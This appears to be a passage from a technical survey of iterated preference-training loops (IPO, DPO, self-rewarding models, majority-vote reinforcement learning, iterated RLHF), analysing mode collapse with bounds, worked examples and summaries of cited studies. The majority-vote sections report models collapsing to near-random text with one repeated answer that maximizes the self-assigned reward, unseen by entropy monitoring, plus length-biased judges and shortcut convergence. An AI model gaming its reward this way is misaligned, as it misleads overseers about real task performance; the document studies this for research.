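Chen and colleagues extend this to any number of answers, assuming strongly transitive preferences. They also assume that each answer does strictly better than the next one in the ranking against at least one opponent. For IPO with $\lambda<1$, they prove two results:

- If $\alpha=1$, the probability of the best answer goes to 1 and the entropy goes to zero. From some round on, the entropy falls every round.
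- If $\alpha<1$, the probability of the best answer eventually stays at or above

$$1-\frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda\delta}{2\tau(1-\alpha)}\right)-1}.$$

Here $\delta$ is $1-\lambda$ times the smallest gap in win rate between neighbors in the ranking, measured against opponents from the fixed source $\pi_0$.

The ratio $\lambda/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ is meant to measure how strongly the loop reinforces itself. A small $\tau$ makes each round's push larger, and an $\alpha$ near 1 lets the pushes accumulate, as in the two-answer case. The role of $\lambda$ is less clear. The ratio includes it because one step of the proof multiplies the whole win-rate gap by $\lambda$. In the update itself, however, $\lambda$ multiplies only the on-policy part of the sample, and it has no effect when there are two answers. Chen and colleagues' corresponding bound for DPO doesn't include $\lambda$. Without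 $\lambda$, the exponent is $\delta/(2\tau(1-\alpha))$, and the main control is $\tau(1-\alpha)$.

The printed bound is often uninformative, because it puts a negative lower limit on a probability whenever the exponential is below 2. One example has three answers with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference and fixed source, $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. At $\alpha=0$ the exponential is 1.29, so the bound is negative, although the best answer ends up with 88% of the probability. At $\alpha=0.9$ the theorem guarantees 91.5%, while the actual probability falls short of 100% by about $4\times10^{-10}$.

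The bound also leaves out any preference the reference has. With two answers, $p=0.6$, $\tau=0.01$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=0$, the bound puts the better answer's probability at 59.8% or more. If the reference favors the worse answer by 10 in log-odds, that probability settles at 50%. The bound therefore requires a reference that doesn't favor lower-ranked answers. The DPO version includes a term for the reference's preference.

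At $\lambda=1$, $\delta$ is zero and the bound again gives no information. The result for $\alpha=1$ doesn't cover fully on-policy sampling either, but the loop still collapses there if the best answer strictly beats every other. The best answer's probability never falls, so the other answers are still often compared with it, and each keeps losing probability relative to it.

A tie between the two best answers can prevent this concentration. Suppose A and B tie against each other, but A beats C 88% of the time and B beats C only 73%. Only comparisons with C separate A from B. With $\alpha=\lambda=1$, $\tau=0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, C disappears within a few rounds, and the policy stays at 63% A and 37% B. If half the samples instead come from a fixed source that draws all three answers equally, the added variety keeps C in the comparisons, so A gains on B every round and the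 policy collapses onto A.

### Sampling better answers more often

A policy that favors good answers also changes the next round's comparisons. For IPO, the gap in log probability that one round creates between answers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \mu_k\,(P_{ik}-P_{jk}),$$

which is $i$'s average advantage over $j$ across opponents $k$. Two good answers both beat a very bad one nearly every time, so that comparison barely separates them. A strong opponent separates them better.

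Chen and colleagues state this as a theorem about a single round. The opponents are ranked from best to worst. If, for every $m$, $i$'s average advantage over the top $m$ opponents is at least its average advantage over all of them, then shifting the sampling toward better-ranked answers widens the gap between $i$ and $j$.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the condition holds for the top two answers but fails for the bottom two, whose win-rate gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.15 as the opponents change from nearly all the worst answer to nearly all the best. Chen and colleagues show that the condition holds for every pair of good answers if preferences are Bradley–Terry and the good answers are few, well above a long tail of bad ones, and not too close to each other in score. With five good answers among 1,000 and the rest at least 5 points lower, neighboring good answers must differ by at least about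 0.09 points, which means the better one is preferred about 52% of the time.

The loop can therefore reinforce itself, because one round favors the good answers and the next separates them further. But the effect can be small. In the three-answer example with a fixed reference and $\tau=0.1$, fully on-policy sampling raises the best answer's final probability by only two percentage points. The effect does not occur under DPO with exact Bradley–Terry preferences.

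### Entropy in the HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues recorded the policy's entropy after the last round for the strongly transitive matrices in their HelpSteer simulations. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of $\log 4\approx1.39$. The final entropy stayed high for weak updates and fell to nearly zero as $\alpha$ or $1/\tau$ increased. It varied most between matrices near the point where collapse began. For DPO, $1/\tau$ had a larger effect than $\alpha$.

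In one of the paper's matrices, the best answer beats each of two others 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time. With $\tau=1$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the fixed-point equation gives the best answer a probability of 31% at $\alpha=0$, slightly above its initial 25%, and 98% at $\alpha=0.95$.

Increasing $\lambda$ slightly raised the average entropy for both IPO and DPO. This conflicts with the paper's advice, which lists on-policy sampling as a cause of concentration. Ties may partly explain the result. HelpSteer scores are whole numbers, so two answers often tie on the attribute chosen for comparison, and the example with A, B and C uses exactly the probabilities that score differences of 0, 2 and 1 produce. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.9$, fixed uniform sampling gives A a probability of 99.3%, while fully on-policy sampling leaves A and B almost equally likely.

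### Can a more diverse reference prevent collapse?

Chen and colleagues conclude that a more diverse reference or sampling source "cannot fundamentally prevent long-run concentration" because repeated rounds dilute the influence of anything fixed.

At $\alpha=1$ this is right, because the update doesn't use the base reference. At $\alpha<1$ the dilution argument applies to the starting policy but not to the reference. Each round multiplies the reference's earlier contribution by $\alpha$ and then adds $1-\alpha$, so the reference has a weight of 1 in the stable policy for any $\alpha<1$. The weight on preferences grows as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

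A fixed reference also limits how far the policy can concentrate. Win rates differ by at most 1, so with an even reference and $K$ answers, the stable policy under IPO can't give any answer a probability above

$$\frac{e^{1/c}}{e^{1/c}+K-1},\qquad c=\tau(1-\alpha).$$

For four answers, this limit is 48% at $c=1$, 71% at $c=0.5$ and 99.99% at $c=0.1$, so the paper's practical conclusion is sound at common settings. A uniform reference, the most diverse possible, doesn't help much when $c$ is small. Raising $\tau$ or lowering $\alpha$ helps more than changing the reference. DPO has no general limit of this kind, because an answer that always wins gets an infinite score.

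*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero if the reference gives every answer some probability, and calls this avoiding mode collapse. This guarantee is weak, since in the IPO column for $\alpha=0.9$ the second answer ends up with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, although 40% of people prefer it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more useful point that the pressure toward collapse comes from the objective itself, while the KL term only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

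Another option is to change the penalty. The KL divergence does two jobs: it rewards spread and it rewards staying close to the reference. Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight. Let $\tau_H$ be the weight on spread and keep $\tau$ for closeness to the reference. With two answers and a reference that developers reset every round, their DPO-style loss gives

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{\tau}{\tau_H}\,x_t+\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{\tau_H}.$$

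In ordinary DPO, $\tau_H=\tau$ and the log-odds between the two answers keep growing. If $\tau_H$ is larger than $\tau$, the log-odds settle at $\operatorname{logit}(p)/(\tau_H-\tau)$ despite the resets, and at $\tau_H=\tau+1$ the model reproduces the population's split. Slocum and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset, so their experiments don't test this loop. They found that quality began to fall when the weight on spread was high, and a middle setting worked best.

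### When one answer is enough

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts prompts into eight types by which differences between answers matter to a user. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, so variety means errors. A math problem also has one answer, but different ways of reaching it can be useful. Requests for a riddle or a gift idea have many good answers. A training loop normally uses the same $\tau$ and $\alpha$ for all eight types.

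With a fixed reference, the strength of people's preferences can still affect how probable an answer becomes. At $\tau=0.1$, one round of IPO gives a probability of 99.3% to an answer that people prefer 99% of the time, and 52.5% to one that they prefer 51% of the time. If the reference is repeatedly reset, both probabilities eventually go to 100%, but the second takes longer.

Resetting the reference can cause collapse even when people have no preference. Suppose two answers are equally good and each round collects 100 comparisons between them. At $\tau=0.1$, chance moves IPO's log-odds by about 0.5 per round. The error stays that size if the reference is fixed, but with resets it accumulates to about 5 after 100 rounds, enough to give one answer 99% of the probability. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes DPO variants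 that let the judge record a tie instead of forcing an arbitrary winner, which would remove much of this noise.

Disagreement between people is a harder case. If 60% choose the first answer, this could mean that everyone is unsure or that 40% of people consistently want the second, and the preference matrix is the same either way. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. Favoring the majority cancels out such errors, but if the disagreement is real, it removes a view that many people hold. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls this misalignment because the model's answers represent only part of the population.

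Concentration can also make problem-solving worse. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique, but only the other technique works. The chance that 16 attempts all use the wrong technique is 76% after one round of DPO at $\tau=0.1$ and 99.5% after a second round with a reset.

### Diversity after preference tuning

Measurements on real models show a large loss of variety, but preference tuning causes only part of it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

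| Version | Training on example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most diversity before DPO began. The Think version was trained on the outputs of just two other models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. The Instruct version was trained on a wider range of sources and lost much more during DPO than the Think version did. These results show that the starting policy of a loop may already be narrow, but they come from single passes of DPO, so they don't show what repeated rounds would do.

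Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the original loss came from removing errors. On math problems, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, the final models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, so a reader who wants several stories to choose from may not be better off.

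It is harder to say how uniform released models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended prompts and reported heavy repetition within each model and between models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that the test was too easy because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Pairs of answers to the same prompt passed the similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time even when their ideas differed. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. There is still no human baseline for comparison.

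The two groups also disagree about remedies. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't restore diversity on their own, but they tested only turning off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased diversity. Prompting can bring out alternatives that still have some probability, which is easier after one round of training than after many rounds with resets.

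Some kinds of training need not narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are too varied for a given dataset and others not varied enough, and that further training on example answers can move either kind toward the right level. Such training has a fixed target distribution, whereas the target in a preference loop with resets moves further toward the winning answer every round.

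## Loops in which the model judges its own answers

The results on oscillation and collapse assumed a fixed preference matrix $P$. In self-rewarding training, $P$ changes whenever the policy does. Self-judging saves the cost of outside labels, but the model's errors in judgement now affect the data that would have to correct them.

### Grading by prompt

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Their procedure works like this:

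1. Train a base model on example answers to instructions and on example evaluations, so that it can grade answers.
2. Have it write several answers to each new prompt.
3. Ask the same model to grade each answer from 0 to 5.
4. Pair the answer with the highest grade and the one with the lowest, and train on the pairs with DPO.
5. Go back to step 2, with the new model as both writer and judge.

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reprints the grading prompt. An answer earns one point if it is relevant, another if it covers a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. Whole-number grades are coarse, so they may not separate the answers to a prompt when all of them are good.

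Later variants are meant to make the judge more reliable. Meta-Rewarding (2024) has the model compare its own judgements too, so each round trains it to judge as well as to answer. CREAM (2025) adds a regularizer that favors rewards that stay consistent between rounds. Temporal self-rewarding (2025) takes the losing answers from the initial model and uses a model trained one step ahead to help pick the winners, which keeps the winning and losing answers from becoming too similar. None of these changes brings in outside information during the loop, so a judge can still be wrong in every round even if its judgements are consistent.

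### Scoring with DPO's own margin

A model trained with DPO can be used to judge its own answers, because DPO implicitly fits a score, $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to each answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues use this score to label new pairs in a method called DICE. They start from a model that has had one ordinary round of DPO on outside preferences. In each further round, the model writes 16 answers per prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest implicit scores become the winner and the loser, and the latest model becomes the new reference.

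It is possible to work out what such a loop does in the ideal case. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before any preference training and $\pi_1$ the model after the round on outside data. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the implicit scores, and DPO fits them exactly. Then

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}\right)=\frac{\pi_t^2}{\pi_{t-1}}.$$

Each round repeats the first round's change in log probability. If outside preferences raised an answer's probability from 50% to 60% in the first round, the next three rounds raise it to 69%, 77% and 84%. After $k$ self-judged rounds, the policy is what the original DPO round would have produced with a KL coefficient of $\tau/(k+1)$. The self-judged rounds add no information about what people want, and they give increasing weight to the first round's scores, including any errors in them.

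The actual DICE method differs from this in two ways that have opposite effects. It always labels the top-scoring answer as the winner, which changes the model more than probabilistic labels would, but it trains for only 300 steps per round, which limits the change.

One error in the raw implicit scores is a bias toward long answers. Winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to length, and choose its size so that winners and losers are about equally long. They also mix in some of the original preference data, which worked best as half of the mix for one model and a tenth for the other.

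The implicit scores were still a fairly good judge at the start. They agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs from the first round, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data.

### Two rounds of gains and then a drop

The main experiments with DICE stop after two rounds. An appendix adds a third round for DICE and for a comparison method in which the model is prompted to grade its own answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' procedure but without its special training in evaluation. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

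| Model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit scores | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted grades | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit scores | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted grades | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |

All four length-corrected win rates fell in the third round. With implicit scores, both models lost about seven percentage points, which was most of what they had gained. The Llama model with prompted grades ended below where it started. Zephyr with prompted grades is weaker evidence, since it had already peaked after one round and lost only 0.19 points in the third. Raw win rates also fell in all four cases, so longer answers alone can't explain the drop.

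Chen, Liu and colleagues call this drop a known problem. They note that Yuan and colleagues' method and a self-play method called SPPO also showed improvement for at most three iterations. They count these as equivalent to two iterations of DICE, because DICE starts after a round of DPO. They used the same prompts in every round and suggest that new prompts might reduce the drop, but they didn't test this.

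It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from self-judging. Repeating DPO on the original dataset with the reference reset, and with no self-generated labels, lowered Zephyr from 13.40% after one round to 4.58% after two. The paper attributes this to stale data and overfitting. Llama held steady under the same treatment, at 22.29% and then 22.50%, but this control has no third round.

### When the score is the model's own probability

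In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory in which self-judging should help over the rounds. Their simpler judge scores each answer by its log probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. The current model is also the reference.

The update follows from the usual solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the reference by $\exp(r/\tau)$:

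$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\pi_t}{\tau}\right)=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\tau}.$$

Each round raises every probability to the power $1+1/\tau$ and rescales, so $T$ rounds raise the starting probabilities to the power $(1+1/\tau)^T$. With two answers, each round multiplies the log-odds by $1+1/\tau$, so they grow much faster than in a loop with an outside judge and a reset reference, where each round adds the same amount. At $\tau=1$, an answer that starts at 60% reaches 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% over four rounds. At $\tau=0.1$, it reaches 98.9% after one round.

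The formula does not depend on which answer is better. Suppose a model solving a math problem gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and another wrong answer 25% of the time. At $\tau=1$ the loop runs as follows.

| Round | First wrong answer | Right answer | Second wrong answer | 1 / top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 2.16 |
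| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 0.05% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | below 0.01% | 1.01 |

The right answer even gains slightly in the first round, because the weakest answer loses more than the leader gains. After that it disappears.

Would a fixed reference help? If the reference follows the policy to a degree $\alpha$, the log-odds between two answers obey

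$$x_{t+1}=\left(\alpha+\frac1\tau\right)x_t+(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{ref}},$$

where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the log-odds under the fixed base. This is the worked example from performative prediction with a multiplier of $\alpha+1/\tau$. The loop settles if the multiplier is below 1, and with a completely fixed reference that means $\tau>1$. At $\tau=2$, for example, a base that gives an answer 60% leads to a stable policy that gives it 69%. At the usual values of 0.01 to 0.1 the multiplier is between 10 and 100, and the log-odds run away despite the fixed reference. With an outside judge and exact Bradley–Terry preferences, DPO with a fixed reference settles at any $\tau$. The difference is entirely due to a judge that moves with the policy.

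### What the guarantee covers

Fu and colleagues measure progress with what they call the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*$ is the most probable answer under the current model. For a single prompt it is the last column of the table. Its lowest possible value is 1, and it gets there only if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A policy with the best possible condition number is therefore a fully collapsed one.

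Their theorem concerns the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its own top answer. With $N$ samples per round, and with logarithmic factors left out, the share of prompts whose top answer has probability $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\Delta\,\delta\sqrt N}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{\left(1+\sqrt{N p_{\min}}\right)^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

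Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in log probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The second term contains the starting model's condition number and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds $T$. The claim that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start is based on this decay.

But "poor" here means unsure, so a model that starts out confidently wrong has an excellent condition number. In the table, the condition number improves in every round while the probability of the right answer shrinks toward zero. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't fit any outside preference, and describe them as a stabilization phase that prepares the model to learn efficiently later. But the later rounds use the same reward, so they don't add outside information either.

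The paper also describes the update as a contraction mapping. The update contracts the condition number but drives policies apart. For example, if two models give the same answer 50.1% and 49.9% of the time, two exact rounds at $\tau=0.01$ bring the first model to near certainty in that answer and the second to near certainty in the other answer. Both models end with a condition number of 1.

Even as a statement about confidence, the bound gains little from the exponential decay, since running the loop forever improves it by at most a factor of two. The definition of $p_{\min}$ includes round 0, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/p_{\min}$, and the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first. For example, if the starting model gives its top answer 1% on every prompt, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ is 10 and $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ is at least 10. Counting $p_{\min}$ only from round 1 would make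 the decay meaningful, but the theorem would then require the model to be reasonably confident after just one round.

The bound provides very little information for long answers. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of 200 tokens, the whole answer has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. The first term is then about 38,000, and if $\Delta\delta$ is no more than 1, the bound stays above 1 until $N$ exceeds a billion samples per round.

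Making a model more confident can be useful because greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with 40%, A leads to three equally likely endings, and B leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with an answer that has a probability of 20%, although the answer starting with B has 40%. Fu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the most probable answer has a probability of one half or less. A loop that concentrates the policy therefore makes the most probable answer easier for greedy decoding to find, and this raises accuracy if that answer is usually right, which has to be tested empirically.

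### Rewarding the majority answer

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning on math problems rather than from DPO. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the most common final answer counts as correct, and training rewards the solutions that reach it. This method uses no preference pairs and updates the model in many small steps instead of a few complete rounds. The feedback is similar, however, because the reward depends on the model's own most common answer.

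Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per step. On two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained with the true answers, though on one of the two, accuracy collapsed after more than two passes over the data. On the third and hardest set, 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving in training with the true answers.

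The collapse happened suddenly, as the self-assigned reward and the distance from the original model jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, give the example of a model that answers "0" to everything. Token entropy was high after the collapse, so a developer who monitored only that measure could have missed it.

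Three remedies worked in Shafayat and colleagues' tests:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on all test sets, and holding out 1% of the training problems with true answers was enough to find that step.
- **Fixed labels.** Taking the majority answers once, from the original model, kept training stable and gave comparable accuracy.
- **Easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO prevented the collapse for three full passes, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the votes agreed, without true answers.

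The first remedy uses outside information, and the second keeps the judge from changing along with the policy. The third presumably works because the majority is more often right on easy problems.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers often try to prevent this kind of collapse with an exploration term, which rewards or enforces variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong it has to be. Their simplest case has one problem with $K$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is its probability $p_i$, the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term with coefficient $c$ pulls the policy toward equal probabilities. The log-odds then change at the rate

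$$p_i\left(p_i-\sum_j p_j^2\right)+c\left(\frac1K-p_i\right).$$

When the answers are close to evenly split and one has a probability slightly above $1/K$, the reward amplifies its lead in proportion to $1/K$, while the exploration term reduces it in proportion to $c$. The even split is therefore stable if $c>1/K$.

Now suppose one answer leads with probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives

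$$c=\frac{K}{K-1}\,M(1-M).$$

The right side is largest at $M=\tfrac12$, where it equals $K/(4(K-1))$. If $c$ is above this value, no policy with a leading answer can last. The two thresholds separate three regimes, shown here for ten answers.

| Exploration coefficient | Where the policy ends up |
|---|---|
| Below $1/K$ (0.1) | nearly always on the answer that led at the start |
| Between the two thresholds | depends on the start |
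| Above $K/(4(K-1))$ (0.278) | the even split |

At $c=0.2$, in the middle regime, the formula gives $M=23.5\%$ and $M=76.5\%$. With the other answers equal, a leader that starts above 23.5% rises to 76.5%, and one that starts lower falls to 10%. Preventing a collapse takes less exploration than undoing one, and it takes the least early on.

These exact values hold only for the agreement reward. With a majority vote among 16 samples and ten answers, the thresholds rise to 0.363 and 0.766, so a coefficient that works for one reward may fail for the other. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does, according to Hwang and Hwang.

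After testing the theory on a small network, they tested it on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. Under the agreement reward in groups of 16, the upper threshold for the coefficient is 0.243. In all four runs, when they slowly raised the coefficient on a collapsed model, its answers spread out again at that value or by the next evaluation.

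Their last test was closer to practice. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 128 math problems in free form, half of them chosen because the model's most common answer was wrong. To encourage exploration, they added a bonus for rare answers. GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. With groups of eight, the theory predicts that the bonus needs a coefficient of about 0.51 if it is added before this division and about 1.4 if it is added afterward. At a coefficient of 0.6, adding the bonus before the division left at most 2% of the eligible problems collapsed after 200 steps. Adding it afterward left 62% to 77% collapsed, about the same as with no bonus.

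The cost was lower accuracy on a single try.

| | Right on one try | At least one of 32 right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – |
| Majority reward, no bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Majority reward with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

The bonus preserved right answers that would otherwise have vanished, but the model hardly improved on its starting accuracy. When a separate model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 60.3% for the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 52.6% after training without it. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in training on a single problem, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the right answer available but can't turn it into the majority answer.

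### One answer to every problem

A model may give the same answer to different problems, which a theory of single problems doesn't explain. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to shared weights. It cites a study by He and colleagues in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

In Ding's model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers. Each problem's log-odds are the sum of its own parameter and a shared parameter that shifts all problems toward the same answer. A problem's own parameter gets only one in $N$ updates, while the shared parameter gets all of them. Confidence in each problem's own answer therefore grows more slowly when $N$ is larger, but chance imbalances in the shared parameter grow at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$. With more problems, the shared parameter has more time to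 outweigh the individual ones.

For votes among three samples, a problem whose leading answer has probability $p$ sharpens at a rate proportional to $F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$. This rate peaks at 0.096, when $p$ is 79%. Below that point, a common push makes the imbalance grow, and above it the imbalance shrinks. Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at about

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{s^2\,\ln\big(0.096/F(p)\big)},$$

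where $s$ is the strength of the shared parameter and $p$ is now the initial confidence. At $s=0.1$ and $p=62\%$ this gives about 500, and the simulated transition came at 536. If every problem starts above 79%, the model predicts no such collapse at any $N$.

Experiments on small Transformers trained to compare sums of digits supported the mechanism. A design that canceled the shared direction never collapsed, and restoring that direction caused collapse. Predictions from the network's initial state were much less reliable: 71% were correct, and in one condition where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across problems. The answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because they came to follow some other pattern unrelated to the task.

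### When wrong votes do little harm

Sharing weights across problems can also limit the damage from wrong labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) ask why majority votes work as well as they do early in training, when many of them are wrong. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. Wrong labels therefore do damage only if their effects point in the same direction, because otherwise they cancel.

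Wilson and colleagues compared the update that majority votes would produce with the one that true answers would produce, on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when the directions are identical. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on every model. They then corrupted the true labels for one model. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% according to the length of the answer reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made it negative, so training would have moved the model away from the right answers.

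This is also relevant to DICE, although DICE uses DPO. A judge that prefers longer answers makes the same error on every prompt, so a larger batch doesn't average it out. The 1,031-character gap between winning and losing answers is an error of this kind. With no original data mixed in, removing the gap raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate after one round from 13.3% to 18.9%.

The benefits carried over to problems outside the training set. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority on 13 of 66 hard problems where its majority had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling would produce by chance. Training that only shifted each problem's answers toward its existing majority could not have corrected these. On the MATH-500 test, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on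 true answers raised it to 84.5%. Under majority-vote training, errors also began to add up slightly from step to step, and the runs stopped long before the point at which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse.

Much of the evidence on these loops comes from Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to improve. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models improved on math and science with self-generated rewards, but Llama 3.2 3B did not improve until they trained it on examples of worked reasoning.

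Studies disagree about frozen labels, which are votes from the original model rather than the current one. Wilson and colleagues find that frozen votes are nearly as accurate as current ones but produce much less of the update that true answers would. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, frozen votes did about as well as current ones and were more stable. The two results come from different models and very different training lengths, so both may be right. Current votes could give a better update direction at first and become dangerous later, once the judge has changed too much along with the policy.

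## Loops in which a reward model is retrained on the policy's answers

In iterated RLHF, the judge used in training is a separate reward model. Each round, developers collect new outside comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model to them, and then train the policy against it with reinforcement learning. Iterated DPO merges the last two steps, so the policy trains only on answers that the judge has compared. In RLHF, the policy keeps writing new answers during reinforcement learning, and only the reward model scores them. By the end, these answers may be unlike any in the comparisons. The next round refits the reward model to comparisons of these answers and trains the policy against it, so each model keeps changing in response to the other.

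If a reward model could represent people's preferences exactly and the comparisons covered every answer, the same scores would fit every policy's data, as with DPO under exact Bradley–Terry preferences. The reward model would then not need to change as the policy changed. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the more realistic case of a reward model that can't represent those preferences exactly. In that case, the best fit to one policy's answers is generally not the best fit to another's, even with unlimited data.

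*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can converge on the same shortcuts. The experiments below all use a fixed outside judge, so any failures come from the reward model and the policy rather than from drifting preferences.

### What refitting should gain

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization with a simulated labeller. A large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from its choices. The gold model can score any answer, so researchers can see when its score and the proxy's diverge.

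They found that the gold score depends on the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the starting policy roughly as $d(a-b\log d)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. The score rises, peaks and then falls. If developers refit the proxy so that the policy covers the distance in $k$ equal rounds, and each round starts the curve afresh, the total is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Refitting over $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ at a fixed total distance $d$. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$, the third $0.41\,bd$ and the fourth $0.29\,bd$. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. The paper leaves testing both assumptions to later work.

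### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

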